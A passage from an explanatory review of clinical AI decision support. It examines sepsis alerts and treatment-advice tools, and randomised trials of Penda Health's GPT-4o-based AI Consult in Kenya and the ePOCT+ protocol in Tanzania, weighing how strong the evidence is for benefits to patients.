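Neither Palepu and colleagues nor Bergamaschi and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to see the same advice with or without its guideline citation, so their results can't show whether citations help doctors reject bad advice or just make all advice more persuasive. The closest evidence comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues, who found that advice with supportive-looking citations was accepted more often, whether it was right or wrong. But those answers may also have differed in other ways, such as sounding more confident, so the citations may not have been the cause.

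An experiment could settle this by giving two groups of doctors identical advice, some of it wrong, and showing the citations to only one group. Some of the wrong advice should cite passages that don't support it, and some should cite passages that do but come from an old edition of the guideline or concern a different kind of patient. A doctor can catch the first kind of error by reading the passage, but to catch the others she also has to know what has changed in the guideline or what makes her patient different. The researchers should also record who opens the links, because a citation that a doctor doesn't read can only make the advice seem more authoritative, not help her check it.

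## Sepsis: AI advice where a treatment protocol already applies

Doctors who treat sepsis rarely need to open a citation, because most of them know the guideline and work under a hospital protocol that follows it. They usually have a plan before any AI advice appears, so the advice can only confirm or change it. Other software works earlier, alerting staff to possible sepsis so that they start the protocol.

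### The first hours

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* cites an estimate of 21.4 million deaths worldwide in 2021, almost a third of all deaths. Patients can die within hours of their first symptoms, but early signs such as fever and confusion have many other causes.

Doctors have to make decisions about sepsis with little information, according to Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*. A blood culture, the standard laboratory test, grows bacteria from a blood sample. It takes at least eight hours and can miss an infection. The doctor also has to judge whether a patient who doesn't have sepsis now will develop it in the next few hours.

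The latest international guideline comes from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), whose panel of 69 people from 23 countries updated the 2021 edition. It advises doctors to take blood cultures, ideally before giving antibiotics, and to measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The deadline for antibiotics depends on how likely sepsis is and whether the patient is in septic shock, which is dangerously low blood pressure caused by sepsis.

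| Likelihood of sepsis | Shock? | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Possible, probable or definite | Yes | Immediately, ideally within one hour |
| Probable or definite | No | Immediately, ideally within one hour |
| Possible | No | Investigate quickly, and treat within three hours if infection still seems likely |
| Low | No | Hold off and keep watching the patient |

Patients with shock or signs of poor blood flow should get at least 30 millilitres of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or at least 2.1 litres for someone who weighs 70 kg. If blood pressure stays low, doctors add vasopressors, drugs that raise it by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure of about 65 mm Hg, or 60 to 65 in patients aged 65 and over.

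The guideline rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for all of its antibiotic deadlines and low for the fluid volume. It also leaves some decisions open. If the first 30 millilitres per kilogram don't restore blood flow, clinicians may give further fluid either generously or sparingly, depending on the patient and the hospital.

### Ignoring, trusting or negotiating

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) examines how clinicians respond when AI recommends a treatment for sepsis. The study used the AI Clinician, a well-known model trained on the records of past intensive care patients. The model assigns each patient to one of 750 typical states and recommends the combination of fluid and vasopressor doses with the best estimated survival.

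In the study, 24 intensive care clinicians each treated four patients on paper while thinking aloud. They had no AI for the first patient and saw its recommendation for the other three. The researchers picked moments when the model's advice differed from what doctors had most often done for similar patients, so disagreement was likely.

Clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice, and in 33% when they didn't. Only 24 decisions were made without AI, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Explanations made the advice seem more useful, but they didn't make clinicians follow it more often.

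Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, and two accepted at least part of its advice every time. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The other 12 "negotiated", for example by accepting the advice on fluid but not on vasopressors, or by changing the dose. One clinician planned to give fluid first and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond. Counting how often people agree with an AI misses such partial or delayed reliance.

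Eight clinicians said they expected the AI to follow the sepsis guidelines, and some lost confidence when it didn't. One clinician thought a patient needed fluid first and objected when the AI recommended vasopressors, saying "we never jump straight to vasopressors". Sivaraman and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the AI was wrong, since some evidence supports giving vasopressors earlier. The 2026 guideline still suggests fluid first, though with very low certainty, and it allows giving both at once for some unstable patients.

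The clinicians were using the guideline to check the AI. This protects patients from AI errors that violate the guideline, but clinicians will also tend to reject advice that improves on it.

Some of the clinicians' objections were unrelated to guidelines. The AI sometimes recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven wanted to examine the patient first, for instance by raising her legs to see whether extra blood flowing back to the heart would help. The AI had no access to such tests.

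### Eight kinds of information

Several of the same researchers then looked for something more useful than a recommendation. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches intensive care records for the 100 patients most similar to the current one and reports what happened to them. The researchers divided this information into eight kinds and combined them in seven displays.

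They tested the displays with 25 fellows, doctors who have finished their residency and are training in a specialty. Each fellow thought aloud while working through four complex cases from real records. They used a different display for each of three cases and had no AI for the other.

| Information shown | Typical effect on the doctor |
|---|---|
| Features the patient shares with similar patients | None that the researchers could see |
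| Features that are unusual among similar patients | Rechecked signs that seemed to conflict |
| Risk of death or of needing vasopressors | Gained confidence from a clear risk that fitted the plan; tried a small treatment first if the risk was moderate |
| Whether the risk differs with the treatment chosen | Chose the treatment with the better outcomes, or kept to usual practice if there was no difference |
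| How often other doctors chose a treatment | Had second thoughts about a rare choice and felt reassured by a common one |
| Whether other doctors mostly agreed on one treatment | Leaned towards the common choice, or accepted that there was no single right answer |
| The mention of a treatment | Considered it |
| A recommended treatment | Accepted it if it fitted their own assessment, and otherwise adapted or rejected it |

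Merely mentioning a treatment may have had a large effect. One patient, a man in his 70s, had received a lot of fluid and needed increasing amounts of oxygen. All the AI displays for his case mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid from the body. Of the 19 fellows who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. With so few doctors, the difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.07). The real patient's doctor gave no fluid and continued vasopressors, and there is no way to tell which plan was better.

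Information from the AI could also lead doctors away from the plan it supported. For a woman in her 60s, the software flagged a history of heart valve disease, a possible reason to limit fluid. The flag led four of the five fellows who saw it to look for other signs of heart trouble, and they decided that the problem had resolved and she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six fellows without AI gave her more than a litre.

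Agreement among other doctors was harder to use well, because knowing that they avoided one treatment doesn't show that the alternative is safe. Fellows choosing between fluid and vasopressors for a woman in her 80s learned that most doctors had not given vasopressors to similar patients. All the fellows then chose fluid. But the doctor who treated her had given diuretics, which remove fluid, and her record included a warning that fluid might leave her needing a ventilator.

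### Decisions the guideline has already made

Before the experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues joined six intensive care teams on their morning rounds and interviewed clinicians afterwards. The clinicians distinguished between decisions that follow a protocol and decisions that depend on judgement. At the first suspicion of sepsis, they readily start fluids, antibiotics and vasopressors, because guidelines and hospital policy call for them. AI information seemed unlikely to change these decisions.

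For such decisions, doctors wanted the AI to confirm what they were doing. One fellow said it adds "an extra level of confidence" when the guideline, the AI and the doctor's plan match. That confidence may be partly misplaced. The AI's data come from patients whose doctors were probably following similar guidelines, so its agreement with a guideline isn't independent evidence that the guideline is right for this patient.

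The finding that AI rarely changes decisions governed by guidelines is based mainly on what clinicians said. The researchers chose all four test cases for their complexity and didn't measure how often doctors changed a routine decision.

A different kind of AI does seem able to change routine care. US hospitals report how well they follow the steps required by SEP-1, Medicare's quality measure for sepsis. Clairyon (2026), a company that sells sepsis software, describes a trial in two emergency departments in which a large language model checked patients' records against SEP-1 and promptly gave physicians feedback. Compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it.

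These results are compatible because a doctor who sees no reason to skip a required step on an AI's advice may still forget to repeat a lactate test on a busy shift. Feedback of this kind reminds her of a rule she already accepts. But the trial's main result concerns adherence, and it comes from the company's own announcement, which gives no survival figures.

### Decisions the guideline leaves open

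The clinicians were more interested in AI for questions such as how much more fluid to give, or when to withdraw several treatments from an improving patient. Doctors often withdraw them one at a time. One fellow said that giving diuretics to a patient still on vasopressors always felt bold, and that it helped to see that similar patients had been more likely to survive when given diuretics. Another valued the AI's data on a treatment because "there's no study on that".

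A doctor can check advice against a guideline where one exists, but here she has little to check it against besides the AI's data. Those data come from patient records, which can make a treatment look more or less effective than it is. Diuretics, for example, will look beneficial if doctors tend to give them to patients who are already recovering. Matching patients on their recorded measurements reduces this problem, but it can't account for what the doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down.

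Fellows called concrete statistics on similar patients "true data" and preferred them to broad recommendations, although the statistics carry the same bias.

Sometimes a protocol's answer is meant for a different kind of patient. A clinician from a neurological intensive care unit told the researchers that preserving brain function can take priority over the sepsis protocol's blood pressure target. For instance, swelling inside the skull makes it harder for blood to reach the brain, so a patient may need a pressure well above 65. The 2026 guideline varies its target by age and recommends a different fluid for patients with traumatic brain injury, but its main recommendation is still a target of 65 rather than a higher one.

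A tool that compared this patient's treatment with the protocol would flag a deliberate choice as a mistake. It would need to account for the brain injury, or at least let the doctor record her reason and turn off the reminders. Someone on the same team called the unit "an evidence-free zone", so its doctors may also benefit most from information on similar patients, if the records contain enough of them.

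### An alert that arrives after the doctor

Zhang and colleagues interviewed five physicians and a nurse about the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert built into widely used hospital record software. The model calculates a risk score from the patient's record and notifies staff when the score passes a threshold, but it gives no treatment advice.

All six had come to ignore it. An emergency physician said it usually lagged three to four hours behind the doctors, so it could flag sepsis in a patient they were already treating. Staff still had to respond to the alert, for example by recording that treatment had begun. The software could show which factors had raised the score, but only one of the six knew this.

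*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* offers a reason for the delay. The model had partly learned to detect doctors' suspicion of sepsis, because doctors who suspect it order tests and treatment, and these enter the record that the model uses. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but the figure fell to 63% when it used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before they ordered a blood culture.

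The clinicians wanted help earlier in their reasoning. One said a score of 10% or 90% might not change the decision, but a prompt to consider sepsis would be useful. Others wanted to know which laboratory tests to order. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a prototype, SepsisLab, which predicts the patient's risk over the next four hours and shows how uncertain the prediction is. It also lists the five missing tests that would reduce the uncertainty most. The doctor can click on a test to see its likely effect before ordering it.

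The researchers used past hospital records to measure how well the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with only the 9.6% that the software selected, so the selected results provided nearly all the benefit of the full set.

The same six clinicians liked the prototype, and one said he would gladly order the tests it recommended. But they tried it on ten old cases in sessions of about half an hour, and nobody measured whether their diagnoses improved. The software recommends tests that would make its prediction more certain, but the doctor may have greater need of a different test, such as a scan to find the source of the infection.

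### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who receive many false or redundant alerts stop paying attention to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. The emergency physician told Zhang and colleagues that doctors in her department already face more than 20 interruptions an hour. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that an independent evaluation of the Epic model found a sensitivity of 33%, and that 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis, or about seven false alerts for each correct one. Staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

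Clinicians paid more attention to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports that the system produced 31,591 alerts in two years of data from five hospitals. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 73% within three hours. TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases, and 38% of the evaluated alerts turned out to be for sepsis cases.

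The developers had worked closely with clinicians, who asked that one hospital's version wait for a sign of organ damage before issuing an alert. Waiting should reduce false alarms, but it also shortens the early warning that makes an alert valuable.

### Why a quick response is not a randomised comparison

In the best-known TREWS study, published by Roy Adams and colleagues in 2022, the system monitored 590,736 patients. The main analysis covered the 6,877 patients with sepsis who had triggered an alert before receiving antibiotics. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours than among the rest. Later reviews often describe this result as the system reducing deaths.

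But nobody assigned patients at random to a quick or slow response. Clinicians decided whose alert to confirm, and their reasons may also have affected survival. An obvious infection in an otherwise healthy patient is quick to confirm and often easier to treat. When several of a patient's organs are failing, the doctor may be unsure whether sepsis is the cause. A ward short of nurses may be slow to confirm alerts and slow to provide other care.

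An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis, of whom 10% die, and another 1,000 have confusing symptoms, of whom 20% die, however fast clinicians respond. Clinicians quickly confirm 800 of the obvious cases and 400 of the confusing ones. Among the 1,200 patients whose cases are confirmed quickly, 160 die, or 13.3%. Among the other 800, 140 die, or 17.5%. Quick confirmation appears to lower the death rate by more than four percentage points, even though it has no effect on survival in this example.

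The bias can also go the other way, because doctors may respond fastest to the patients who are closest to death. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as age and blood pressure, but not for everything the clinician saw. The study also compared faster and slower responses at hospitals that all had the software, so even if a quick response does save lives, it doesn't follow that hospitals with TREWS do better than those without it.

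In May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the system. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) repeats Johns Hopkins's claim that the system has cut deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals, but doesn't include what that reduction was measured against.

COMPOSER, a sepsis alert that Clairyon now sells, has a similar record. IBTimes UK's *Palantir AI Software Saved Nearly 900 Lives at One Florida Hospital* reports that sepsis deaths fell by 17% after two emergency departments introduced it. This figure compares patients before and after the change, so other improvements in care could have contributed. An alert can also lower the death rate without preventing any deaths, by leading doctors to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 sepsis patients die, and a new alert adds 20 mild cases who all survive, the death rate falls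 from 20% to 16.7%.

### What randomised trials have measured

Randomised trials avoid these problems, but few exist. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies of machine-learning alerts. Only three measured results in real care, and one of those three was randomised. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes that trial and one other.

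| Trial | Result | With alert | Without alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai hospital, 574 patients with sepsis | Antibiotics within one hour | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| | Antibiotics within three hours | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| | Median time to antibiotics | 46 minutes | 50 minutes |
| One emergency department, 598 patients with sepsis | Median time to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| | Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |

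Alerts can therefore make doctors follow the protocol faster. The benefit was small in Thailand, where patients already got antibiotics quickly. In the second trial, the software also notified a pharmacist automatically, so the gain may not be due to the alert alone. That trial's result for days out of hospital is the better evidence that patients benefited, but it comes from a single centre.

### When the alert is wrong

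Both trials measured the treatment of patients who had sepsis. They left out patients who triggered an alert without having sepsis, who are the people an alert is most likely to harm.

Suppose the 71-year-old woman with the cough weighs 70 kg and is breathless because of heart failure. Her fast breathing and heartbeat trigger a sepsis alert. If staff treat the alert as a diagnosis of septic shock and follow the protocol, they may give her 2.1 litres of fluid in three hours, which her weak heart may be unable to handle. They may also give her antibiotics she doesn't need, which can cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria.

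The 2026 guideline gives them good reasons not to do this. It says doctors should not rely on a single test to confirm or rule out sepsis, and should consider the individual patient when choosing how much fluid to give. If infection is unlikely and the patient isn't in shock, they should hold off on antibiotics. Kathryn Pendleton, an intensive care director at the University of Minnesota, said in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship* that the guideline is now somewhat less insistent on antibiotics within an hour, and that doctors can test first if there is a reasonable chance it isn't sepsis.

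The guideline also suggests a "code sepsis" protocol, in which a positive screening result brings the team to the bedside to discuss the diagnosis and speed up treatment. This gives them a chance to notice the heart failure. A hospital loses that safeguard if its alert orders the treatment directly, or if staff feel obliged to start it. One physician complained to Zhang and colleagues that when the software flags possible sepsis, "I have to do everything I'm supposed to do".

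To measure this harm, researchers would have to follow everyone who triggers an alert and record the fluid and antibiotics given to those without sepsis. In the comparison group, the software could run silently, as the Madrid consultation assistant did, to identify the patients who would have triggered an alert.

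## Kenyan primary care: an AI check aligned with national guidelines

AI Consult checks the diagnosis and treatment of nearly every patient at Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. It has been tested in one of the first randomised trials of whether an LLM improves patients' health as well as clinicians' decisions.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year of supervised practice. Officers often have no doctor to consult because sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Vyonne Njeri, an officer who uses AI Consult, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour.

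### From a button to a background check

Penda's first decision support, in 2019 and 2020, was a set of decision trees that gave officers reminders about some common conditions. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, although Penda made other improvements at the same time. But the trees couldn't cover the variety of patients an officer sees in a day.

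In February 2024, Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult, in which officers clicked a button to get an LLM's comments on their notes. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* combines usage records with interviews and focus groups involving 42 staff. Officers used the tool in 4% of visits at first and 47% eight months later. Whether they used it depended partly on how complex the case seemed. The researchers warn that overconfident clinicians will underuse a tool that comments only on request.

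The second version, from January 2025, therefore runs automatically. Whenever the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends her notes to GPT-4o without the patient's name. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before continuing, though she doesn't have to change anything.

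Penda had considered running the check only when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then she had usually explained the plan, which was awkward to take back. Checking each part as she writes it avoids this and keeps the arrangement mostly clinician-first. A comment on the history can still influence the diagnosis she writes next.

### A summary instead of a citation

AI Consult is less closely tied to guidelines than systems that retrieve and cite them. AMIE and the Madrid assistant search a library for guidance relevant to the patient. AI Consult instead gives GPT-4o a fixed set of instructions, which describe Penda's clinics, summarise relevant guidelines and give examples of what should get each colour. The officer sees the model's reason but no guideline passage to check it against.

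This keeps the tool fast, but the summary can't include everything. For anything it leaves out, the model has to rely on its training data, most of which comes from richer countries. In a survey of users, one officer asked Penda to add Kenyan guidelines and mentioned problems with meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure. Another wanted advice that accounted for which drugs were available locally.

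Advice can also match the guideline and still be dangerous. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when officers still used the button. They judged that the advice matched local guidelines in 1,455 records (99%), but they also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Only 14 records had advice that didn't match, so at least 101 of the 115 with harmful recommendations had advice judged to match the guidelines.

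Officers ignored a lot of the advice, leaving their notes unchanged in 62% of the records. But 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 records, the risks in the officer's original notes were fully resolved.

Penda's own audit of 100 cases from the first version had found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of cases contained harmful advice, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards, or the tool may have changed between the reviews.

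### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, studied the second version as Penda introduced it between January and April 2025. At each of 15 clinics, Penda randomly assigned half the officers to use it. It ran silently for the others, so the researchers could see which alerts those officers would have received. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had AI. They rated each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

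| Type of error | Reduction with AI in February | Reduction with AI in March and April |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The study's main results cover March and April, when AI prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%, so errors remained very common.

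Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would tend to make a real difference between the groups harder to detect, so it doesn't explain the improvement.

A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts officers for missing details, and by the end of the study officers with AI wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. History-taking errors fell more than any other type. Some officers in the comparison group may have asked the right questions without writing down the answers.

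OpenAI funded the study, and its staff took part in the analysis.

### Getting officers to use the alerts

The February results were weaker partly because officers rarely acted on the alerts. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits in the first weeks ended with an unresolved red alert, even though only one group was supposed to see the alerts. Penda found that the software was too slow in busy clinics and that some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines.

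Penda made the software faster, and respected colleagues coached officers to write their notes during the visit. Penda also told each officer how often they left alerts red and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without it.

Ranking officers this way rewards them for clearing the AI's alerts, whether or not the alerts are correct. The reviewing physicians found a diagnostic error in only 46% of visits where the final alert about the diagnosis was red. An officer who changes her diagnosis to clear the alert will therefore sometimes replace a correct one.

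The officers also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which at least one part of the record was marked red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% with AI and stayed at 45% to 50% without it. The officers may have become better clinicians or learned to write notes that the tool would not mark red. The study did not test them with the tool switched off.

### Two deaths

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, including two about patients who died. The researchers considered both deaths potentially preventable with correct use of AI Consult. But neither is a clear case of an officer rejecting a warning.

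One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. AI Consult generated several red alerts recommending a closer exam of the heart and lungs, but the officer was in the comparison group and couldn't see them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The alerts recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. This case came early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear and Penda did not yet record whether officers had acknowledged them.

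None of the 12 reports described harm caused by the AI's advice. This is weaker evidence of safety than a review of records, because staff file a report only when they notice that something has gone wrong.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether the second version made patients better off. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

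The trial included 9,691 patients. Interviewers phoned patients after three and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had experienced treatment failure, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a harmful event or death.

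Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), so the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. After adjustment, however, the estimated odds of failure were about 23% lower with AI. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.08, where a value below 1 means lower odds of failure with AI.

The raw and adjusted results can differ because the trial did not divide patients evenly within each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, 90 saw an officer with AI and 585 saw one without it. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the raw totals partly reflect where each group's patients came from. The adjusted analysis allows each clinic and each officer to have a different underlying failure rate.

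An invented example with two clinics shows the effect.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

AI reduces the failure rate by a quarter in each clinic, but the overall rate is higher with AI because most of the patients treated with AI came from the clinic where failures were more common.

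Something similar probably happened in the trial, but the published tables don't break down failures by clinic, so they can't confirm it. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI. This is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

The adjusted estimate is the better guide because it compares similar patients, but it doesn't establish a benefit, since the margin of error runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures" and adds that it was not statistically significant. Readers could still take this to mean that fewer patients in the AI group had failures, when slightly more did.

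### Better notes, the same antibiotics

The family physicians also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of a better grade were 1.74 times as high for the recorded diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. These grades, all given by Kenyan physicians, support the 2025 results. But officers could copy the software's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may sometimes have been grading the AI's wording.

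Prescribing for fever did not improve. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, officers gave antibiotics to 76% with AI and 79% without it. They handled antibiotics correctly, which includes withholding them when unnecessary, for 42% of these patients with AI and 46% without it. The trial had only 315 such patients, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit of giving antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained for the tool to change.

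Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI, while using the model cost four cents. Officers may have chosen cheaper drugs. The comparison excludes what Penda spent developing the software and coaching its staff.

Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe but acknowledge that the trial was too small to rule out rare harm.

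### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified.

The panel judged every decision, including decisions to follow the AI, so this last figure is not the rate at which officers wrongly rejected good advice. The trial's flow chart gives separate counts for decisions to follow the AI and decisions to reject it.

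| What the officer did | Alerts | Decision justified | Decision not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

Officers rejected the advice outright in 214 of the 716 unjustified decisions (30%). In most of the others, they followed only part of it, for example by ordering one of two recommended tests.

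The panel seems to have expected officers to follow good advice completely. Officers fully followed advice rated safe and appropriate in 180 cases, and the panel called the same number of fully compliant decisions justified.

Officers could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They ignored 206 of the 918 alerts with good advice (22%) and 17 of the 42 alerts whose advice the panel rated as unsafe or inappropriate (40%). They followed the other 25 (60%) at least in part. Underreliance was still the more frequent problem because bad advice was rare.

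Some of the apparent underreliance may have been reasonable. The AI and the panel both depended on the officer's notes, which may have omitted a good reason for her decision, such as a test the patient couldn't afford. The AI could also overlook a reason she had recorded. One user in the 2025 study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

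A review of red alerts also can't reveal errors that the AI missed. In the 2025 study, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where AI Consult's last rating of the treatment was green. A green rating is therefore only weak evidence that the treatment is right, though Njeri values the tool for giving her a "second thumbs-up".

### A fixed protocol in Tanzania

ePOCT+ is a tablet tool that takes a stricter approach than AI Consult. It leads clinicians through a protocol for sick children under 15, based on Tanzanian and international guidelines. They enter the child's symptoms, signs and test results, and the tool proposes a diagnosis and treatment using an algorithm that experts wrote in advance, rather than an LLM. Clinicians can reject the proposals but see them before settling on a plan, whereas AI Consult gives feedback afterwards.

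*A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial covering 44,306 consultations at 40 Tanzanian health facilities, which were randomly assigned to use ePOCT+ or provide their usual care.

| | ePOCT+ | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Children who received antibiotics at the first visit | 23.2% | 70.1% |
| Children not cured or improved after a week, or with an unplanned hospital stay | 3.7% | 3.8% |

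The researchers aimed to reduce unnecessary antibiotics without leaving more children ill, so both results count as a success even though the children did not recover better.

Clinicians did not use the tablet for nearly a quarter of the patients at the ePOCT+ facilities, and the figures in the table exclude them. When Tan and colleagues assumed that all these patients had received antibiotics, the reduction was still 34 percentage points.

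Besides the protocol, the facilities received devices for measuring oxygen levels and tests for C-reactive protein, a substance in the blood that rises with inflammation and can help distinguish bacterial from viral infections. Mentors visited every two or three months, and clinicians could compare their antibiotic prescribing with that of other facilities. Similar digital protocols in Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, South Africa and Uganda produced smaller reductions or none, so leading clinicians through fixed steps is not enough by itself.

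A test result may make it easier to withhold an antibiotic from a feverish child, because the clinician can show it to the parents. AI Consult can recommend a test but doesn't supply one. ePOCT+ also covered only children, and its mentors concentrated on antibiotics and on getting clinicians to use the tool. Penda's officers used AI Consult for patients of all ages, and their coaching in the 2025 study had focused on clearing red alerts of every kind.

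### What clinicians did and what they recorded

ePOCT+ required an answer about nearly every sign on a standard checklist for sick children before the clinician could continue. To see whether clinicians actually made these checks, Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2024), in *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, placed observers in 450 consultations at 18 of the facilities.

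Clinicians with the tablet assessed an average of 46.4% of 14 major symptoms and signs, compared with 26.3% under usual care, but still missed more than half. They measured the breathing rate in 29% of the children who needed it, although a fast rate is an important sign of pneumonia. A completed checklist did not mean that the clinician had examined the child. However, not every answer entered without an observed assessment was invented, because the tablet accepted estimates for breathing rate and temperature and a recent measurement for weight.

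The observers also saw more children receive antibiotics than clinicians recorded, 37.3% versus 30.6% at facilities with ePOCT+ and 76.4% versus 67.8% at the others. The tool's benefit was still large by their count. Neither Penda study had observers in the room, so the evidence for their gains in diagnosis and treatment comes entirely from what officers wrote.

Even observed prescriptions can seem more appropriate than they are. With ePOCT+, 81.9% of antibiotic decisions were rated appropriate, compared with 51.4% without it. But the researchers judged only whether the prescription suited the clinician's own diagnosis, which could be wrong.

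### Why fewer errors did not mean measurably healthier patients

If the notes can be trusted, AI Consult prevented many errors, yet the trial found no clear benefit to patients. The 2025 study found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without AI, but treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the trial. Most diagnostic errors therefore had no consequences that the trial could detect, which makes the lack of a clear benefit less surprising.

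If reducing diagnostic errors by 16% also reduced treatment failures by 16%, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a larger fall, from 2% to 1%. Detecting the smaller fall would take roughly 95,000 patients, based on a standard formula and the trial's allowance for differences between officers. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

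The real benefit could be even smaller, because clinicians' errors don't cause all treatment failures. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care patients have illnesses that get better without treatment. For example, a patient with a virus can recover even if the officer mistakes it for a different one.

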